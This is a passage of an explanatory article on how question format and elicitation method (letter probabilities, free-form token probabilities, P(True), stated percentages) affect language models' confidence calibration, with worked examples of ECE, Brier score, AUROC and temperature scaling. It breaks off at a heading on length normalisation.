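# How question format and elicitation method change language models' judgements of their own correctness

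## Ways of asking a model whether its answer is right, and how they are scored

A language model's confidence in an answer is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the chance that the answer is right. Researchers read it from the probabilities the model computes while producing text, have the model label an answer true or false, or ask it to write a percentage. These methods can give very different numbers for the same answer. Probabilities read from the letters of multiple-choice options often match accuracy well, while confidence in answers the model writes itself is usually less reliable. People and software act on these numbers. For instance, a program may withhold an answer or pass it to a human when the confidence is too low.

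### Token probabilities, base models and instruction-tuned models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. The token probability of a piece of text is the probability that the model assigns to it in this way.

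Answering a question is a case of the same thing. After a question about the first US president, a model may put 0.60 on "George" and then, with "George" in place, 0.95 on "Washington". For an answer made up of the tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$, given a question q, one multiplies such steps together:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \cdots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

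Multiplying the two token probabilities gives 0.57. Each additional token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long answers get low probabilities whether or not they are correct. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.75 here.

The meaning of the probabilities depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has learned to predict the next token in large collections of web pages, books and code. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and often on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, warn against treating a base model's output as an attempt at the right answer. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer to explain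 the mistake, and a base model that continues a question with a wrong letter may be reproducing that pattern. Their argument concerns tests of reasoning, but it also makes a high probability from a base model weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems. Researchers can still count how often the model's most probable letter is right.

### One question in four forms

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, illustrate their formats with a question about the first US president. In slightly altered wording, and with a request for a percentage added, it takes these forms:

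| Form | Text given to the model | What serves as confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | Who was the first president of the United States? (A) Barack Obama (B) George Washington (C) Michael Jackson. Answer: | The probability of "B" as the next token |
| Free-form | Who was the first president of the United States? Answer: | The probability of the words the model goes on to write |
| True/false | Who was the first president of the United States? Suggested answer: George Washington. This is (A) true (B) false. Reply: | The probability of "A", the label of "true" |
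| Percentage | Who was the first president of the United States? Give an answer and the chance, from 0 to 100%, that it is right. | The percentage the model writes |

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) follows the usual procedure for questions with lettered options. It takes the model's probability distribution at the point where the answer should start, keeps only the valid letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model puts 0.02 on A, 0.72 on B, 0.06 on C and the remaining 0.20 on tokens that are not options. The letter probability of B is then 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90. Discarding the 0.20 does little harm here, but if most of the probability had gone to other tokens, the letter probabilities would describe a reply that the model was unlikely to give.

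Free-form answers have no fixed list of options over which to rescale probabilities. The model splits its probability between correct wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington", so a low probability for one may reflect the availability of other wordings more than uncertainty about the fact.

In the true/false form, the researcher gives the model a proposed answer, which may come from the model's own earlier output or from elsewhere, and measures P(True), the probability of the label for "true". P(True) is also the probability of an option label, but the options are the same for every question.

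The percentage is a different kind of measure because the model writes it as text. Papers call it verbalized confidence; a plainer term is stated confidence. Prompts for it vary. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses a prompt from Tian and colleagues (2023) that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asks for a whole number and labels the ends of the scale "no confidence at all" and "absolute certainty". Stated confidence has a large practical advantage because it needs no access to the model's probabilities, which, as Terranova and colleagues note, commercial services often do not provide.

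### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Each form yields a confidence for each answer, and an answer key or a grader adds whether the answer was right. Everything below needs only these two inputs. Confidence is calibrated if, among the answers that receive confidence p, a fraction p are right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. It is also separate from accuracy, because a weak model can be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5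 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The GPT-4 report had included such figures.

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

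The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence of a right answer} > \text{confidence of a wrong answer})$$

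with one answer of each sort drawn at random and ties counting half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: AUROC is how often one would win by betting that the right answer carries the higher confidence. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

This example uses ten invented answers, five right and five wrong, and three sets of confidence scores for them. The expected calibration error (ECE) uses ten bins of width 0.1.

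| Answer | Outcome | Bunched scores | Flat scores | Split scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | right | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | right | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | right | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 6 | wrong | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
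| 10 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| ECE | | 0.445 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.424 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The bunched scores rank the answers perfectly, since every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, but they are very poor as probabilities. All ten fall into the top bin, where the mean confidence is 0.945 and the accuracy is 0.5, which gives the ECE of 0.445. A user who reads 0.90 as a nine-in-ten chance will trust five wrong answers. With some graded answers, the same user could find that a threshold between 0.94 and 0.95 filters out every error.

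The flat scores, by contrast, give every answer a confidence of 0.50. Half the answers are right, so the ECE is exactly zero, but the scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes zero ECE with chance-level ranking as a degenerate case. Any model can achieve it by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and adjusting the scores afterwards can't recover a ranking because they are all the same.

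The split scores are calibrated and informative. Four of the five answers scored 0.80 are right, and one of the five scored 0.20 is right. Among the 25 possible pairs of a right answer and a wrong one, the right answer has the higher score in 16, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher score in 1. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80.

The Brier score rates the split scores best, but it also rates the useless flat scores above the perfectly ranked bunched ones. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that the Brier score breaks down into several parts, including calibration error. The flat scores get 0.25 entirely because half the outcomes are right and half are wrong. The split scores lower this by 0.09 by separating a good group from a poor one. For the bunched scores, the penalty for overconfidence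 outweighs the gain from ranking.

ECE and AUROC also diverge in real measurements. Kim and Kang measured the token probabilities of identical free-form answers after two different prompts. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308), while AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Mean confidence rose from 0.149, which was too low in most cases, to 0.732, which was too high in every case. This shift barely affected ECE, which measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

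### Choices that change the ECE

When a model assigns a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question, researchers have to decide which probabilities to count. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from the probabilities of all options, right and wrong, but follow convention and compute ECE from the top option alone. They note that this makes the ECE larger. Suppose a model always puts 0.85 on one of four options and 0.05 on each of the others, and its top option is right 70% of the time, with the remaining 30% spread evenly. If only top options count, the ECE is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. If all options count, three quarters of the probabilities are 0.05 on options that are right 10% of the time, a gap of only 0.05, so the same model's ECE drops to 0.075.

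Nixon and colleagues argue for including the other options in the score, because a physician may care a good deal about the second or third most likely disease. They concede that when there are many options, most of the probabilities are tiny and nearly always belong to wrong answers, and these can swamp the score. Neither version is the correct one, but scores from the two are not comparable.

ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Equal-width bins divide the confidence scale at 0.1, 0.2 and so on, while equal-count bins each hold the same number of answers. Kim and Kang use ten equal-width bins, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten equal-count bins. In the worked example, the bunched scores have an ECE of 0.445 with equal-width bins and 0.475 with two equal-count bins of five answers. The second figure is higher because the right answers, whose confidence was slightly too low, no longer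 offset the wrong ones. Nixon and colleagues warn that this kind of cancellation within a bin can make a poorly calibrated model look good.

The choice between equal-width and equal-count bins matters most when confidence clusters on a few values, as stated confidence does. Dai and Wang computed ECE both ways from the same answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For GPT-5.2, the ECE was 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-count bins; for LLaMA-4-Maverick, it was 0.115 and 0.078. Equal-count bins gave the lower ECE for both models, but they don't always do so. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins also raised LLaMA-4-Maverick's ECE from 0.115 to 0.145. Differences of about 0.03 between papers may therefore come from the choice of bins alone.

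Small samples bias ECE upward. If ten perfectly calibrated answers with confidence near 0.5 each fall in a separate bin, every bin has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE is near 0.5. In simulations, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned ECE can overstate the true error, that the best number of bins changes with the sample size, and that equal-count bins are generally less biased. AUROC and the Brier score avoid these binning problems because they don't use bins.

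### Best option, true answer, likely success

The four forms also differ in which event the probability refers to, and no scoring rule can correct for confusing these events.

A letter probability shows how strongly the model favours an option over the others listed. Kadavath and colleagues observe that the model needs only the relative weight of the options to choose well. If John Adams replaces George Washington in the example, no option is right, but the rescaled probabilities still add up to 1, and Adams would probably get most of the total. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports this experiment on decision models, which are services that return a probability for each supplied option without writing any text. After every correct choice was removed, the mean confidence in the chosen option was still 0.49 to 0.71 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts,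 and 0.74 to 0.87 on two other datasets. A high letter probability is therefore evidence that an option is true only if the list contains a true answer.

P(True), or a percentage given for a proposed answer, measures the model's confidence in that answer alone. Separate judgements of competing answers, such as Obama, Washington and Jackson, need not add up to 1, and in practice they do not. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four mutually exclusive options separately. The average totals ranged from roughly 135% to 243% when the prompt attributed the answer to the user, and from roughly 198% to 315% when it attributed the answer to the model. A total of 315% is an average of nearly 79% per option.

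Whether the model will answer correctly is a matter of the model and the question, before there is any answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues call this probability P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. If both quantities were perfect, they would be related by

$$P(\text{IK}) = \sum_a P(\text{model writes } a) \times P(a \text{ is right})$$

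If a model answers a question correctly with "George Washington" nine times in ten and incorrectly with "John Adams" otherwise, its P(IK) should be 0.9, while P(True) should be close to 1 for Washington and close to 0 for Adams. P(IK) should also change when the model becomes more likely to produce the right answer, even though the truth of that answer stays the same. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho hall of fame was placed before the question. A high P(IK) does not always indicate knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times in four, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans.

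Researchers can also ask for this forecast as a percentage. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses one prompt that shows only the problem, tells the model not to attempt a solution, and asks how likely the model is to solve it. A second prompt shows the problem with the model's answer and asks for the probability that the answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared such estimates from before and after answering, using 1,800 samples per domain. In nearly all settings, the later estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, though mostly by modest amounts. The gain was largest in mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that are not apparent from the question alone.

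## Why the probabilities of option letters look well calibrated

Confidence read from option letters tends to match accuracy better than other measures of confidence. This is partly because of how developers train language models and partly because of what the models must do to answer by letter.

### What the lettered format makes easy

The prompt for the question about the first US president already contains the names Obama, Washington and Jackson, so the model has to compare three names rather than recall one. Kadavath and colleagues call it crucial to show the model the options before it answers, because otherwise the probability of an answer would be split among its different wordings.

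Each option also has a single-token label. The researcher reads one distribution at one position, so a long option doesn't lose probability for each extra token. After the usual rescaling, only the relative probabilities of the option letters matter. A service that reveals only the most likely tokens may omit some letters. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could obtain only the top five tokens for GPT-4o, so they set the probability of any missing letter to 0.

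Finally, mean confidence over all options always equals the share of options that are right, even if the model knows nothing. With four options, the rescaled probabilities add up to 1, so their mean is 0.25, and exactly one option in four is right. Free-form answers have no such constraint, so a model can put 0.9 on every answer it writes and be right 30% of the time. The constraint also doesn't ensure that confidence in the top option is calibrated. A model that puts 0.97 on a random letter and 0.01 on each of the other three still averages 0.25, but its top option is right only a quarter of the time. The constraint therefore improves apparent calibration more in charts that count all options than in an ECE based on top options.

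### Why training rewards matching frequencies

Pre-training adjusts a model to lower its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many questions that the model can't tell apart, and the next token is B in 70% of them and C in the rest. If the model gives B the probability v and C the probability 1 − v, its average loss is

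$$L(v) = -0.7 \ln v - 0.3 \ln(1 - v)$$

The slope of this function is zero where 0.7/v = 0.3/(1 − v), which gives v = 0.7. The loss there is 0.611. It rises to 0.693 if the model puts 0.5 on B, to 0.765 at 0.9, and to 1.389 at 0.99. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probability is called a proper loss, or proper scoring rule. The squared difference in the Brier score is another. Accuracy lacks this property, because the model picks B and is right 70% of the time at any v above 0.5.

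Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training a model on a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. A proper loss is lowest for a model that outputs the true probabilities, but real models come from a restricted family that probably doesn't contain such a model. Their counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Points of one class lie evenly between −3 and 1, and points of the other lie evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 on the left, 0.5 in the overlap and 1 on the right. No S-shaped curve can match these steps, and the curve with the lowest log loss is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but its log loss is higher.

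Błasiok and colleagues replace the popular belief with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. A predictor f is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function κ applied to its outputs lowers the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

If outcomes that receive 0.7 occur only 60% of the time, a κ that turns every 0.7 into 0.6 lowers the loss. If no such correction helps, every output already matches the frequency of the outcomes that receive it. This condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, and a mediocre predictor can meet it. A large neural network could make a smooth correction like this with a few extra layers, so a well-trained one has probably already made it. However, the condition applies to the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely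 that their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were poorly calibrated. Language models train on so much text that their training loss is close to their loss on new text. Błasiok and colleagues prove the link between the condition and calibration, but present its application to today's networks as a heuristic.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to language models. They expect a base model to be calibrated when it can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Lettered options are the simplest case, because this prediction is the model's next-token distribution.

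The argument has gaps for exam questions, because training covers a mixture of text, whereas researchers measure calibration on one test at a time. For example, a model might put 0.8 on its top option in both history and law, and be right 90% of the time in history and 70% in law. It would be perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two subjects but off by 0.1 in each. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the condition would have to hold on each test separately. They assume that it does, which is plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of the training text.

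Log loss also rewards predicting what a text contains, whether or not it is true. If a textbook deliberately prints a wrong answer, as in the case Chan and colleagues describe, the best prediction is the wrong letter. The argument applies only to training that uses a proper loss, which excludes much of the training developers do after pre-training.

### The results of Kadavath and colleagues

The best-known evidence comes from four base models that Kadavath and colleagues trained on 850 billion tokens each. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The tests included every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench (a large, varied collection by many contributors), as well as MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods), QuALITY (questions about long passages) and LogiQA (logic problems).

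The largest models were well calibrated on all of these tests. Calibration almost always improved with model size. It was typically good without worked examples in the prompt and better with five. Kadavath and colleagues drew the examples at random from the test itself, and for BIG-Bench from the same task as the question. The examples therefore showed the model both the answer format and the kind of question being asked, and either may explain the gain.

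The large models were well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was hard for them. Across BIG-Bench tasks, calibration error had no noticeable correlation with accuracy once accuracy was rescaled so that guessing counted as zero.

Calibration was poorer in BIG-Bench's default format, which also shows the model all the options. That format puts the word "choice" before each option instead of a letter, and the model has to write out the full text of the option it picks. Seeing the options is therefore not enough to explain the good calibration with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the single-token labels help, although their comparison changes both the labels and the length of the answer.

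*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar improvement in calibration from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. On practice material for the US medical licensing exam, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

### Calibration without knowledge

A model can get a perfect calibration score on lettered questions without knowing any of the answers. If a test has four options per question and each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 has an accuracy of 25%, whichever letter it chooses. Its confidence is also 25%, so its ECE is 0.

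This is the same problem as the flat scores, and an AUROC of 0.5 again shows it. Accuracy at the level of guessing is also a warning. The Brier score is easier to misread. For the chosen option it is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, which looks better than the 0.25 from answering yes/no questions by tossing a coin. It is lower only because wrong answers are more common and so easier to predict.

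A model might be able to rule out two of the three wrong options on half the questions and none on the rest, and guess among the options that remain. If it gave its choice a probability of 0.50 on the first half and 0.25 on the second, its ECE would also be 0, but its accuracy would be 37.5% and its AUROC about 0.63.

Real letter probabilities contain some information about correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) measured them in GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, after telling the models to output only an option's label. The AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 on four-option factual questions and ten-option science questions. Even at 0.80, a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher confidence than a randomly chosen correct one about one time in five.

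### Instruction tuning and the temperature fix

Training that rewards good responses gives a model a different incentive from log loss. In the earlier example, suppose the model chooses B with probability v and C otherwise, and gets a reward of 1 when it is right. Its average reward is 0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v, which is highest when it always chooses B (v = 1), even though B is wrong 30% of the time. Real training is more complicated, but Kadavath and colleagues describe a similar tendency for predictions to collapse towards the most rewarded behaviour.

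They saw the effect in models they had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kind of responses people prefer. These models' letter probabilities looked very poorly calibrated, but dividing the models' raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

The raw scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With a temperature T, the probability of letter i is

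$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is its logit. At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Suppose these are 0.97 for B and 0.01 for each of the other three letters. B is 97 times as probable as each rival, so its logit is higher by ln 97, or 4.57. Dividing by 2.5 shrinks the gap to 1.83, and $e^{1.83}$ is about 6.23. B now has a weight of 6.23 against 1 for each rival, so its probability is 6.23 / 9.23 = 0.675. If such answers were right about two thirds of the time, the correction would calibrate them.

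Temperature never changes which letter is most probable on a question, so accuracy stays the same. With more than two options, it can change which of two questions has the higher confidence, and so can change AUROC. For example, if the top option on one question has a probability of 0.80 and the other three share the rest equally, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the top probability to 0.47. On a question where the probabilities are 0.79, 0.208, 0.001 and 0.001, the same temperature lowers the top one only to 0.58.

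More recent models show the same pattern. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of models from four families on MMLU and found the instruction-tuned versions consistently overconfident. Choosing the temperature by the usual method, which minimises log loss on questions with known answers, lowered the average ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.098 for the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

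Luo, Wang and colleagues reduced the calibration error to 0.086 without an answer key. They chose the temperature that brought the instruction-tuned model's letter probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions on which both models picked the same letter. When the models disagree, the base model's confidence refers to a different answer, and matching it can push the temperature up without limit.

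Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, refine this method. They keep the questions on which the models disagree but give them less weight when base models offer little support for the instruction-tuned model's choice. These are some of their results on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams:

| Instruction-tuned model | ECE before | ECE after one fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|
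| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.504 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.380 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.301 | 0.031 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.372 | 0.050 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.231 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 0.206 | 0.034 |

A single temperature per model removes most of the calibration error. Instruction tuning seems to have increased the gaps between the letters' logits much more than it changed the gaps' relative sizes, so the large ECEs in the middle column are weak evidence that the models became worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. It is less clear whether one temperature works across subjects. Kadavath and colleagues used 2.5 for all three of their tests, but the two later studies fitted a new temperature for each dataset, and for each subject on MMLU. Kadavath and colleagues also warn that heavier reinforcement learning could distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

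Calibration also depends on the kind of further training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model on questions answered in full sentences. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also been trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The argument about proper losses predicts this result, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

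### When the letter is not the answer the model writes

A base model given "Answer:" will usually continue with a letter if the format calls for one. A chat model may start with "Sure" or refuse to answer. If it puts 0.95 on "Sure" and 0.010 on the four letters combined, including 0.006 on B, rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 still gives B 0.60. The model may nevertheless choose another option after "Sure".

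Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens. They gave six chat models each question ten times with the options in different orders, and compared the most probable letter at the first token with the option chosen in the written reply. A second model, trained for the purpose, identified the option in the reply. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a single letter, the results were as follows:

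| Model | Letter and written answer differ | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first-token letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1, 7B | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2, 7B | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral Instruct, 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

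Overall accuracy hides much of the mismatch between a model's most probable letter and its written answer. For the Mixtral model, the accuracies of the two differ by less than half a percentage point, but the chosen options differ on 9% of questions. Refusals account for some of the mismatch. The smallest Llama model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, although each question still had a most probable letter. On survey questions about public issues, where refusals are more common, the same model's mismatch rate reached 66.2%.

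The prompt can also influence the letter directly. When Wang, Ma and colleagues showed the largest Llama model a template that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time. With no template and an instruction to start with a letter, it selected C 32.1% of the time. The written answers were spread more evenly, so the template affected the measurement more than it affected the model's replies.

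Reading the probabilities a little later did not solve the problem in *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Llama 2 always began with a space, and Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter. Reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma made the chosen letter slightly more stable when the prompt changed, but it remained less stable than the written answer. At the first token, Gemma's letter differed from its written answer on 56.8% of questions. The letter was right on 30.2% of questions, barely better than guessing, while the written answer was right on 50.8%.

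The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the mismatch was smallest for those that followed the instruction best, so these rates should not be applied to current models. But because mismatches can occur, a study that reports letter probabilities should also report how much probability the letters had before rescaling, or how often the most probable letter matches the reply.

### Letter probabilities after reasoning

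Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The letter then comes after a text that often names it already, and its probability depends on that text as well as on the question. If r stands for the reasoning, the two are related by

$$P(\text{B} \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q) \times P(\text{B} \mid q, r)$$

Suppose 60% of the reasoning texts that a model might write for a question end in favour of B and 40% in favour of C, and that the model then gives the favoured letter a probability of 0.99. The final token's probability is 0.99 in either case, so it doesn't show that the model's overall chance of answering B is about 0.60.

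Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured the effect on MMLU. They asked seven models for just a letter, and then for at least three steps of reasoning followed by a letter. Reasoning raised both accuracy and the average probability of the chosen letter. That probability rose more for wrong answers than for right ones, which better accuracy can't explain. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions on which a model chose the same option both ways.

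| Model | ECE, direct | ECE, after reasoning | Same option: ECE, direct | Same option: ECE, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2, 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5, 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
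| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, ECE rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI. On questions where the chosen option stayed the same, ECE rose for all seven. Accuracy on those questions also stayed the same, so the increase comes entirely from the change in confidence.

In one of their examples, the model gave the right answer a higher probability after reasoning that didn't support it. The question asks which of four conditions is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model's reasoning wrongly described all four as symptoms, so it gave no grounds for choosing any of them. The model still chose correctly, picking bradycardia (a slow heartbeat) with a probability about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, the model reached a wrong answer through coherent but mistaken reasoning and gave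 its letter 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The letter probability may therefore still help rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, even when it is far too high.

Michael and colleagues had the same problem in a study with a preregistered analysis. They had planned to score token probabilities against accuracy, but their prompts asked for reasoning first. They judged the letter's probability to be significantly biased once the reasoning contained the answer, so they moved the comparison to an appendix with a warning.

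Reading the letter probability before the reasoning ended did not help in Kumaran's test of Gemini 3 Flash on difficult graduate-level questions, most of which had ten options. When a separate prompt asked for the model's current answer 95% of the way through the reasoning, the model had often not settled on an option, and the AUROC of the letter probability was about 0.52. After the reasoning was complete, the AUROC was 0.58, but the probabilities were bunched near certainty, and a measure of saturation based on the top option's probability had risen from about 9% to 71%. Both AUROCs are below the range of 0.62 to 0.80 for models that answered directly, but those models faced easier tests, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

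The uncertainty may be easier to find in the reasoning itself. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, reports that answer tokens can be highly probable after mistaken reasoning, and that improbable tokens earlier in the text may point to the mistake. Averaging over a step's tokens does not reliably capture this signal. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), standard confidence scores from token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 at the first step, whether or not the final answer was right, and their calibration got worse in later steps.

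Another approach is to let the model reason through a question many times and count how often it gives each answer, which estimates the left side of the equation above. Nakkiran and colleagues did this with 50 free-form answers per question. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples.

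## What changes when the model must write the answer itself

When a model writes its own answer, it spreads probability over every text it could produce. The probability of one text is the chance that the model writes exactly those words, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is correct.

### One fact in several wordings

Take a model that is certain that George Washington was the first US president but has no fixed way of putting it. Its possible answers might look like this, counting each word as one token:

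| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Geometric mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | 2 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Washington | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| It was George Washington | 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| The first president was George Washington | 6 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The most likely answer has a probability of only 0.40, but the other 0.60 is spread over different wordings that name the same person. A user who treats 0.40 as the model's confidence will think the answer is more likely wrong than right. On a question about an obscure award, the same model might put 0.40 on one person and divide the other 0.60 among other people. The two answers have the same token probability, but only the second involves doubt about the fact.

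Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect. They studied an older way of running multiple-choice tests, in which researchers compare the probabilities of the options' full texts instead of their letters. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 prefers "USA" to "Canada", but it prefers "Canada" to "U.S. of A.", because hardly anyone writes the latter. Their remedy divides the probability of each option y after the question x by its probability after a short generic text, such as "the answer is:":

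$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{generic}})}$$

The ratio measures how much the question raises the probability of a wording, so rare wordings are no longer penalised. Scoring answers this way raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA (school science). However, the ratio can't serve as a confidence, because it doesn't give the probability that an answer is right. For example, a wording whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05 scores 50, whether or not it is likely to be correct.

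*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between wordings can't change which option wins when the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the best option has probability 0.55, the next has 0.25 and unlisted texts have 0.10, the gap is 0.30, so the best option still wins. But its measured confidence could be up to 0.10 too low, because the unlisted texts might include other wordings of it.

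### Long answers and length normalisation

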